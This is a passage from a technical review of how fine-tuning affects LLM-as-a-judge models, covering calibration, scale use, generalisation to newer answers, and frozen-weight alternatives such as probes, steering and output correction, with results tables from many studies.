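|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 81.4% | 0.057 | 0.058 | 36 |
| 4B, 3,000 intent-set examples | 77.5% | 0.092 | 0.085 | 55 |
| 4B, 95,461 intent-set examples | 74.9% | 0.134 | 0.101 | 49 |
| 4B, 9,000 mixed examples | 81.4% | 0.067 | 0.067 | 44 |
| 0.6B, none | 56.7% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 34 |
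| 0.6B, 95,461 intent-set examples | 53.7% | 0.204 | 0.158 | 48 |
| 0.6B, 9,000 mixed examples | 55.0% | 0.118 | 0.082 | 41 |

Training on the full intent set more than doubled the larger model's calibration error on the smaller test. The model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. But its loss on held-out examples from one of the training sources fell from 0.65 to 0.001, so testing only on data similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem.

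The shift towards "yes" came from gaps in the intent set, which contained no yes/no questions and had "none of these" as the right answer in only 250 of its 95,461 examples. The average probability of catch-all options such as "none of these" fell from 0.056 to 0.010. The bias towards "yes" appeared within the first 100 training steps, so shorter training would not have prevented it. Fine-tuning on the mixed set did much less damage.

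Training made the smaller model better calibrated, even when its accuracy fell. It had started out badly overconfident, so there was more to correct. Each row comes from one training run, and small differences on 231 questions could easily be chance, but the two models also moved in opposite directions on the standard benchmarks.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also reports better calibration, in a reward model that assigns a probability to each grade. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way cut its calibration error on RewardBench from 26.7% to 10.6%, and a version also trained on coarse quality levels reached 5.2%. High confidence can be well calibrated. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning of RoBERTa gave an average confidence of 0.96 and a calibration error of 0.018, while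 LoRA gave lower confidence (0.76 to 0.80) and a higher error of about 0.15.

Judges that haven't been fine-tuned for judging can also be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found calibration errors of 39% to 47% for GPT-4o, depending on how it measured confidence. Some of this overconfidence may come from the general training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which that training significantly worsened the calibration of next-word probabilities. A judge fine-tuned from a chatbot may therefore start with worse calibration than the pre-trained model had. The model's internal states may still hold useful information about confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), a small classifier on those states gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than the judges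 stated in words, for both fine-tuned and prompted judges.

### Losing part of the scale

When the verdict is a grade from 1 to 5, cross-entropy treats the five grades as unrelated labels. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) points out that if the right grade is 1, cross-entropy penalizes probability placed on 5 no more than probability placed on 2. *REAL* (2026) still describes cross-entropy as standard practice for training judges.

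A judge can stop using much of the scale even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose annotators give one kind of answer a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and a better kind with probabilities of 15%, 45% and 40%. A judge that has learned both distributions exactly but outputs the most likely grade will give all of these answers a 4. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, preserves the difference, giving 3.95 and 4.25. The problem gets worse if 4s are also overrepresented in the training data, as they were for the earlier version of Themis.

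Chiang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that minimises the squared error of the judge's average grade, weighted by the probability it gives each grade. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on about 100,000 examples graded by GPT-4. Across four test sets, the average correlation with the reference grades was 0.488 for ordinary training and 0.623 for the squared-error version, both without written reasoning. The two versions also turned probabilities into grades differently, so the loss may not account for the whole gain. Without any fine-tuning, the average grade correlated at only 0.247, so here the gains from training far outweighed any damage. The squared-error loss doesn't constrain the judge's confidence. A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has an average grade of 3, so its error is zero when the right grade is 3.

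Judges without fine-tuning also favour some scores over others. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases when asked to use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that prompted models squeezed clinical scores towards the middle more than supervised models did, and that showing them scored examples reduced the effect without removing it. But complete collapse seems rare. Each of the 25 judges tested by Bellibatlu and colleagues used at least four points on a five-point coherence scale.

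Fine-tuning can widen or narrow a judge's use of the scale, and the effect seems to depend largely on the balance of grades in the data. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained a model to predict the scores a judge would give. The model's calibration was worst at the ends of the scale before training, but it was good across the whole range after training on data resampled to cover the scores evenly.

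### Following the rubric and the format

If every training example has the same rubric, a judge can reach a low loss by learning which answers get which labels, without using the rubric. The loss then doesn't penalize the judge if it stops responding to changes in the instructions, and some published judges do follow unfamiliar rubrics poorly. Li and Wagle's intent set had four fixed instruction templates, and many of its items could be solved by matching keywords. After training on it, the 4B model was more often misled by keywords in hard questions.

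Fine-tuning can also damage the format of the reply. Li and Wagle's main loss compares only the permitted answers, so it doesn't constrain what the model writes afterwards. They therefore added a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. Without it, the 4B model added unwanted text after its answer on 69 of the 231 questions, though its benchmark scores barely changed. With the full penalty, it never added any. Models trained with LoRA alone also broke the format, so LoRA could not replace the penalty.

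Fine-tuning can improve some of a weak model's judging abilities. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to judge answers about charts. The model became much better at keeping to the required format and at judging whether answers followed instructions, but its overall bias increased.

### A constant shift in vision-language models

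The drift towards "yes" resembles a shift that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Expertise*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They compared a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with versions fine-tuned on biomedicine, food or satellite images, and averaged the difference in internal state over many inputs. The shift hardly depended on the image, with an average size, on a normalised measure, of 0.265 for the correct image and 0.285 for a blank one.

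The biomedical version's accuracy on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell from 55.0% to 34.7%. On general questions, it was also less affected than the original model when the researchers swapped in the wrong image, which suggests it relied less on the image. When they subtracted 0.6 times the shift from the model's internal states, accuracy rose to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. Subtracting 1.2 times the shift reduced accuracy to 3%. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave no reliable improvement.

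In a training run of 10,000 steps, the shift had nearly its full effect on behaviour after about 1,000, although it kept growing. Replacing half of the biomedical data with general examples reduced the model's insensitivity to the image by only about a fifth. The harm varied between models, and the food and satellite versions lost less than three points on MMStar. Subtracting the shift recovered 46% of the loss in a second model family but only 2% in a third, which feeds images into the network differently.

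A similar shift would not change a reward model's verdicts, because adding the same vector to the model's final internal state for every answer moves all the scores equally. In a judge that writes its verdict, the same vector can raise the probability of one verdict token on every item. In Li and Wagle's 4B model, the probability of "yes" rose on 58 of the 74 yes/no questions, which roughly fits this pattern, but they did not test whether a constant shift was the cause.

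## How do fine-tuned judges perform outside their training data?

Developers usually test a new judge on held-out items from the same source as its training data. In use, it will also be given new questions, answers from newer models, and sometimes a different kind of judging task. Judges did badly on such items in early tests, and the researchers blamed fine-tuning. Later studies that compared judges with the models they started from found more mixed results.

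### Four early judges on each other's tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four open judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. The judges have 7 or 13 billion weights and date from 2023. The table gives accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the correlation with GPT-4's grades.

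| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing directly | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

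Fine-tuned judges failed worst when the format changed. Prometheus chose the right answer in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, but its accuracy more than doubled when it graded the two answers separately and the researchers compared the grades. Judges already trained to compare pairs had smaller drops in performance on pairs from a new source. On PandaLM's test, Auto-J beat PandaLM and JudgeLM nearly matched it. Auto-J's test was hard for every judge, including Auto-J and GPT-4.

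On MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, JudgeLM's accuracy was 48.7%. The other three fine-tuned judges scored 52% to 55%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. The fine-tuned judges did worse on the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks more polished. JudgeLM scored 23% to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the other three did about as badly. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

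Huang and colleagues also asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge a single aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy or toxicity. In eight of nine comparisons, naming the aspect in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points compared with the judge's usual prompt. The researchers conclude that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions. The ninth comparison fits this conclusion less well, because naming the aspect raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on SALAD-Bench, a safety test.

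Other changes to the prompt did not help either. When the researchers told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their old format. Adding a few worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. But it also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, so some of JudgeLM's drop may not be due to fine-tuning.

### Had the judges become classifiers?

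Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occurred because training on one task with one fixed prompt had turned each judge into a task-specific classifier. To support this, they trained three more models on the same data. The first was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that only picked a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size, also with a new output layer.

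The three models did about equally well on most of the test sets. On JudgeLM's test data, they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's, their grades correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with the labels and at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another. If their errors had been unrelated, the correlation between two models would have been only about 0.83 × 0.85, or 0.70, so their errors were largely similar.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the classifier explanation than it seems. GPT-4 wrote the labels, and its grades contain some randomness that no judge could predict. Three judges that had each learned GPT-4's typical grade for every answer would therefore also agree with one another more than with the labels. The experiment does show that the ability to write text added little on familiar data, but not that the three models would fail in the same way on unfamiliar data. On LLMBar they may not,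 since a DeBERTa classifier beat all four published judges on each of the adversarial parts, though it still scored only 27% to 55%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger judges' bias toward fluent, wordy answers may come from their training as text generators. If so, the bias existed before they were fine-tuned as judges, and the fine-tuning failed to remove it.

The study also mainly compares the judges with GPT-4, a much stronger model, rather than with the models they were fine-tuned from, so we can't tell how much of the gap fine-tuning caused. Open models not tuned for judging also score below 50% on LLMBar, as *Opening LLM Judges* showed. The study's best evidence that fine-tuning itself did harm is probably the rigid output format, since chatbots like Vicuna can normally give reasons when asked.

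The judges' errors were partly predictable from their uncertainty, which Huang and colleagues measured by how spread out a judge's probabilities were over the possible next words. On SALAD-Bench, JudgeLM was right on 95.1% of the half of the items where it was least uncertain, compared with 82.5% of a random half. Sending the more uncertain half to GPT-4 raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%.

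*JudgeBench* (2024) compares fine-tuned judges with their base models. Many of the fine-tuned judges scored below 50%, but two Skywork judges, built on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, beat prompted judges using the same base models by 12.6 and 5.1 points. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved a judge that still scores low, if its base model was even weaker.

### Answers from newer models

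A judge trained today will soon have to compare answers from models newer than its training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with olympiad-style maths problems from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

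They fine-tuned three base models, each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used GPT-4o judgements that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used a right and a wrong judgement of the same pair of answers to train the judge to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The third method combined the two. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

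The table shows maths results for judges trained on older models' answers. In each cell, the first figure is for older models' answers and the second is for newer models' answers to the same questions. None of these questions had appeared in training.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Supervised | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 46.1% → 41.9% | 39.4% → 33.9% | 58.5% → 55.3% |
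| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 45.9% → 41.9% | 56.4% → 54.9% | 56.7% → 53.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 47.5% → 46.6% | 68.6% → 65.4% | 71.4% → 65.2% |

All nine trained judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not produce judges that generalise reliably to more capable models. But the models without fine-tuning also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without it, so the newer answers were probably just harder to judge. Training raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on older answers and 19.3 on newer ones, so almost all of the benefit carried over. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges lost about one point on average, slightly less than the models without fine-tuning.

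Training on newer answers raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the two methods that used DPO. Averaged over all nine judges, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on newer answers and fell by 1.1 points on older ones. A small part of what a judge learns is therefore specific to the models whose answers it trained on.

Continual training, which trains an existing judge further on newer answers, requires less training than starting from scratch. When Singh and colleagues tried it with the DPO judges, the accuracy gap between older and newer answers shrank for all three base models. They conclude that retraining from scratch then offers almost no further benefit for two of them, but their accuracy figures don't support this. On newer answers, continual training added 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral,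 and judges trained from scratch on newer answers were still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. For Ministral and Mistral, the gap shrank mostly because accuracy on older answers fell. Continual training ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch, so a longer run might have worked better.

### Questions the judge has not seen

Singh and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set with their accuracy on answers to questions the judges had never seen. The 18 maths comparisons covered three base models, three training methods, and older or newer answers. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of them, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, and the average difference over all 18 was 4.9 points. This time the models without fine-tuning lost only 0.3 points on average, so training did produce the gap.

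A judge trained on a maths problem may remember the right answer, which would help it with any new pair of answers to that problem. The gap between seen and unseen questions would then reflect an advantage on familiar questions, not damage from training. Mistral-24B, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO on newer answers, scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones, where it had scored 38.0% before training. DPO generally gave a larger gap than supervised fine-tuning, and the largest base model had the largest gaps. A team whose test set shares questions with its training set will probably overestimate its judge by several points.

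These judges had far more data than most teams can collect from people. Each maths training set had about 70,000 examples, and every pair had a known right answer. A judge trained on a few hundred human preferences might transfer less of what it learned to new data. Singh and colleagues also report only one result per setting, so differences of a point or two could be due to the random seed.

### Consistency before and after fine-tuning

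*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six fine-tuned judges with their base models on a test that needs no human labels. The test has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the order changes. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, no ranking fits a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

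The table gives results for the harder version of the test, where one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six answers. Lower figures are better.

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Pairs with contradictory verdicts, before → after | Verdicts that must change, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% → 49.0% | 11.2 → 7.7 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% → 75.7% | 11.2 → 11.5 |
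| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 52.8% | 12.4 → 8.2 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 64.3% | 12.4 → 10.3 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 76.5% → 59.2% | 11.6 → 9.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 44.0% | 8.9 → 6.6 |

Five of the six judges became more consistent on both measures after fine-tuning. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would do so on all of them. The base models contradicted themselves on more than half, which suggests a strong bias towards one position. Fine-tuning seems to have removed much of that bias, but most of the tuned judges were still near or above 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs.

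JudgeLRM-3B was the only judge that got worse. Feng and colleagues attribute this to human biases in JudgeLRM's training data, and suggest that the 7-billion-parameter version could use reasoning to handle noisy examples that the smaller one overfitted. They did not test this by training on cleaner data. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results also depended on the subject. JudgeLRM-3B became slightly more consistent on maths and safety, but much less consistent on factual questions, where its rate of contradictions rose from 75.8% to 90.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on every subject, and its largest gains were also on maths and safety.

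A consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, barring ties in length, and LLMBar shows that fine-tuned judges can favor such surface qualities. Feng and colleagues found that contradictions correlated with errors on LLMBar's adversarial items (a rank correlation of 0.80) and on RewardBench 2 (0.89), but none of the thirteen general-purpose models they tested was fine-tuned as a judge. For fine-tuned judges, *JudgeBench* shows that the Skywork judges were more accurate than their base model, the same model that Skywork-Critic improved on in consistency.

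### When the task itself changes

Fine-tuning has mostly helped judges when their task stayed the same and only the questions or answers were new. It has most clearly hurt them when the format changed, or when a shortcut that worked on the training data stopped working.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle a change of format. They trained judges to answer yes or no about a single image, for instance whether it was unsafe, then asked them to choose the better of two images. They compared the judges with the same base model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. The scores below are macro-F1, an average that gives each possible answer equal weight.

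| Judge | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Match between image and text, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best score on single images and the worst on pairs. On pairs, a format new to it, the judge scored nearly 24 points lower on safety than its base model, even though it had trained on image safety. Prometheus also failed on pairs, but here we know that the base model could do the task.

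The judge trained with reinforcement learning improved in both formats. Wu and colleagues credit this to the reasoning it wrote before each verdict, which they think led it to learn the criteria themselves. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the training method. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably help, though. In *Beyond Correctness*, De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge biomedical answers. Reinforcement learning alone lowered its accuracy by 6 points on held-out items from the same sources as the training data. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning produced their most accurate judge, at 81%, and its verdicts varied less between reruns than the base model's.

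Supervised training on verdicts alone can still improve a judge's performance outside its training data. *Lost in Translation* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give verdicts on image-and-text tasks without reasoning. On a different benchmark, it did 14% better than the same model with a direct prompt, and 10% better than with a prompt that asked for reasons.

A shortcut can fail even when the format stays the same. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the judge reads a record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and names the step where it went wrong. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights, using two seeds. They then altered the records so that the task continued after the error, which left the correct answer unchanged. The fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the same change had lowered the 8-billion-weight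 model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. Every answer that became wrong moved to a later step, just past the point where the agent's original reasoning ended.

The judges had apparently learned to look for the end of the reasoning, which was a good predictor of the error in the training records. This is another case of underspecification, and measuring accuracy on unaltered records would not have revealed it.

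## With few human labels, is it better to leave the weights alone?

With about 100 labelled items, methods that leave the weights alone do about as well as LoRA and train far fewer parameters. At 256 labels, two comparisons give opposite results. With a thousand or more labels from a single task, LoRA usually gives the more accurate judge, but researchers have barely measured whether it also gives the more stable one.

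### What each method fits

The methods below all start from a pre-trained model and a set of human labels, and differ in what the labels can change. The counts in the last column come from different models, so only their rough size matters.

| Method | What the labels determine | Numbers fitted, in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Output correction | How the judge's score translates into a human grade | 3 |
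| Probe | How much weight to give readings from inside the network | 41 |
| Attribute reweighting | How much each quality of an answer counts | 87 |
| Steering | A shift in the internal state at one layer | Up to 115,000 |
| Learned prompt | 32 vectors placed before the text | 131,072 |
| LoRA | A correction to some weight matrices in every layer | 10.1 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 23.6 billion |

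Output correction needs only the judge's scores, so it also works on commercial models that a team can't open up. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the chance that a person gives grade k or higher as

σ(b·z − c_k),

where z is the judge's score. The human labels determine the slope b and one cutoff c_k for each step of the scale. For a two-way verdict, z is the log-odds of the judge's probability. A judge that gives answer A a probability of 95% has z = 2.94. If the labels show that such a judge is overconfident, the fit might give b = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0, which brings the probability down to 81%.

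This correction can't fix a judge that ranks answers wrongly. As long as b is positive, a higher z always gives a higher corrected score, so the ranking stays the same. The correction can only change how confident the judge is and where one grade ends and the next begins. Adding other features to the formula, such as the answer's length, removes this limit but requires more labels.

A probe can change the ranking because it uses information that the verdict leaves out. After each layer, Mukherjee and Sitaram apply the model's output layer to the internal state, which shows the verdict the model would give if the network ended there. A 40-layer model yields 40 readings, each averaged over both orders of the answers. They then fit a logistic regression with 40 weights and a constant. They also tried a larger probe that uses 48 summary features of the internal state itself.

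In attribute reweighting, the method in *JudgeProfile*, the frozen judge compares two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Logistic regression on the human labels then determines how much each comparison should count. The regression takes little compute, but judging each pair takes 174 calls because the judge compares the answers on every attribute in both orders.

Steering changes the judge's internal state h partway through the network. In *Human-Residual Steering*, the new state is

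h′ = h + αV a(x).

The columns of V are 8 or 16 directions, a(x) sets how far to move along each direction for item x, and α scales the whole shift. A small linear function predicts a(x) from the internal state and the judge's original scores. The remaining layers, still frozen, turn h′ into a new set of grade probabilities.

To test whether changing one layer is enough, the researchers first used the test items' own human ratings to calculate the best shifts for that layer. Those shifts removed 68% of the distance between the judge's ratings and people's. Changing one layer can therefore make most of the correction, and the hard part is predicting the right shift for an item that nobody has rated.

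The learned prompt of Janusko and colleagues consists of 32 vectors that have the same form as word embeddings but need not correspond to real words.

### A hundred labelled items

Maia Polo and colleagues tested output correction on six judges with 20 to 320 labels, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. On average across the judges, the correction improved accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy for both grades and pairwise votes. Putting labelled examples in the prompt instead worked poorly. The researchers did not fine-tune the judges on the same labels, but two of the six, Prometheus and Selene, were already fine-tuned judges. A team can therefore use output correction on both fine-tuned and frozen judges.

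*Human-Residual Steering* reports the comparison with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below measure how far the judge's probabilities are from individual human ratings, so lower is better. The output correction here is more flexible and uses the probabilities of all the grades.

| Task and labelled items | No fitting | Output correction | Steering | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (skills shown in an answer), 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
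| SummEval (coherence of summaries), 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent (sentiment of sentences), 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent, 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

With 100 items, any of the three methods captures most of the available gain, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. Going from 100 to 1,000 items improves output correction by only 0.010, steering by 0.023 and LoRA by 0.059. Output correction has so few parameters to fit that adding more items soon stops helping.

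The experiments used more human labels than the table shows. Each item had three to five human ratings, and the researchers kept the full validation sets, which had 320 items for SummEval, 404 for FLASK and 3,707 for DynaSent. They used these sets to choose which version of the model to keep for LoRA and steering, but chose the settings for output correction from the training items alone. A team with only 100 labelled items in total would not have these extra labels, so LoRA and steering would probably do somewhat worse.

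### Two comparisons at 256 labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram gave the 41-number probe and LoRA the same 256 human labels. The table shows average accuracy for four judges on LLMBar, JudgeBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs with safety labels.

| Method | Mean | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 55.0% | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Probe | 63.4% | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
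| LoRA | 72.4% | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% |

The probe, which leaves the weights alone, achieved about half of LoRA's average gain, so on these figures LoRA was the more accurate method on average. The probe did well on LLMBar, but on the safety pairs it was 7.5 points worse than the verdict it was meant to improve. LoRA did better on both, and neither method helped on JudgeBench.

*JudgeProfile* reports the opposite. It compared LoRA with attribute reweighting on held-out pairs, first using 256 labels from each of 17 datasets (4,352 in all) and then using all 35,156 training pairs.

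| Judge | No fitting | LoRA, 256 per dataset | Reweighting, 256 per dataset | LoRA, all labels | Reweighting, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat LoRA on all four judges, and LoRA left two of them less accurate than before. With all the labels, LoRA did better on the three Qwen models. The researchers suggest that an overall preference doesn't show which of the judge's perceptions or priorities LoRA should change. Reweighting solves an easier problem because it keeps the perceptions fixed and learns only the priorities. This restriction becomes a disadvantage once there are enough labels to learn more.

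Reweighting is no guarantee against harm either. With 32 labels per dataset, it lowered accuracy slightly on two of the four judges.

The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain the conflict. A probe's 40 readings all measure how far the model leans towards one verdict, while the 87 attributes describe the answers in much more detail. Reweighting also fits separate weights for each dataset, which helps when their standards conflict. For example, the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. LLMBar, by contrast, has one simple pattern that LoRA could learn from a few examples. This can't be the full explanation, because LoRA's largest lead over the probe was on the safety pairs, which have no such pattern in length.

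The *JudgeProfile* result is also only partly about human judgement, because just nine of the 17 datasets have human labels. The rest use labels from AI models or a benchmark's own answers. In one of these, RM-Bench, differences in style nearly reveal the answer. Without RM-Bench, reweighting with all the labels improves the 21 judges by an average of 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

Keeping only the six most heavily weighted attributes for each dataset reduced the calls needed to judge a pair from 174 to 12, and accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the full version. The researchers chose those six using all the training labels, however, so a team with few labels might choose worse ones.

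### When length gives the answer away

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a length-confound score to predict whether a probe will help. The score is how often a fitted rule that uses only the lengths of the two answers picks the human's choice. The table compares this score with results averaged over 50 judges. Averaging the verdict over both answer orders uses no labels.

| Benchmark | Length-only rule | Judge's verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
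|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

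The higher the length score, the more the probe gains over the verdict (rank correlation 0.90). In a second run with a new seed, the original scores predicted the gains just as well (0.95). Below a score of about 60%, the probe does no better than averaging over both orders, give or take two points. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score is above 75%, but they took this threshold from the same eight benchmarks and advise rechecking it elsewhere.

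A team can calculate the score from the labels it already has. With 256 labels, the score's standard error is about three points, which is small enough to tell 50% from 75%. With 30 labels, the standard error is eight or nine points, which makes the score much less useful.

A high score for the length-only rule is also a warning that a judge can match the labels by attending to length. On both RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, the rule beat the probe in the table, though the larger probe, at 84.6%, did slightly better than the rule on LLMBar. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the smaller probe's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 75.8% to 61.0%, compared with 50.0% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the probe uses some information besides length, but less than its original accuracy suggests. They report no such check for LoRA, whose 88.1%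 on LLMBar could also come partly from preferring short answers.

Like fine-tuned judges, probes can learn a shortcut that fails on other data. A probe fitted on LLMBar lost 29 points when used on RewardBench 2. Probes fitted on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the judge's own verdict in only one case out of eight.

Other frozen judges have the same problem. *Human-Residual Steering* fitted each method on one rating task and tested it on another, using seven tasks. On the same kind of error score as before, output correction averaged 0.732, LoRA 0.786 and steering 0.850. All three did better than the unfitted judge, which scored 1.096, but much worse than judges fitted on the task being tested, which scored between 0.450 and 0.489. Steering transferred worse than LoRA even though it leaves every original weight unchanged.

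The length score applies to comparisons between two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected probes to give no advantage when a judge grades one answer at a time, since there is no second answer to compare its length with. They tested this on two sets of graded answers in Indian languages and found no advantage. But the human grades had almost no correlation with either the judges' grades (−0.01 and 0.01) or the probes' (0.02 and −0.05), so this result is weak evidence about tasks that judges can do. On 11 rating tasks in English, steering raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579, so internal states can contain useful information about grades too.

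### A small judge trained on 97 questions

Some of the evidence for fine-tuning on few labels comes from a very small model. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, collected 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service and seven answers to each. Experts scored all 679 answers on six criteria, with two sets of scores per answer. Wang and Lee then used LoRA to train a version of Qwen3-1.7B with four-bit weights to output the six scores.

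The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The trained judge scored 0.577, while the best proprietary model, GPT-5-mini with no examples in its prompt, scored 0.246. The gain is 0.33, although the abstract gives it as 0.23.

The score of 0.577 is probably too high. Wang and Lee enlarged the dataset by rewording prompts, reordering their parts and masking words before splitting it into training and test sets, so altered copies of the same item could have ended up in both sets. Without these additions the judge scored 0.430, which is the safer figure and still well above GPT-5-mini's.

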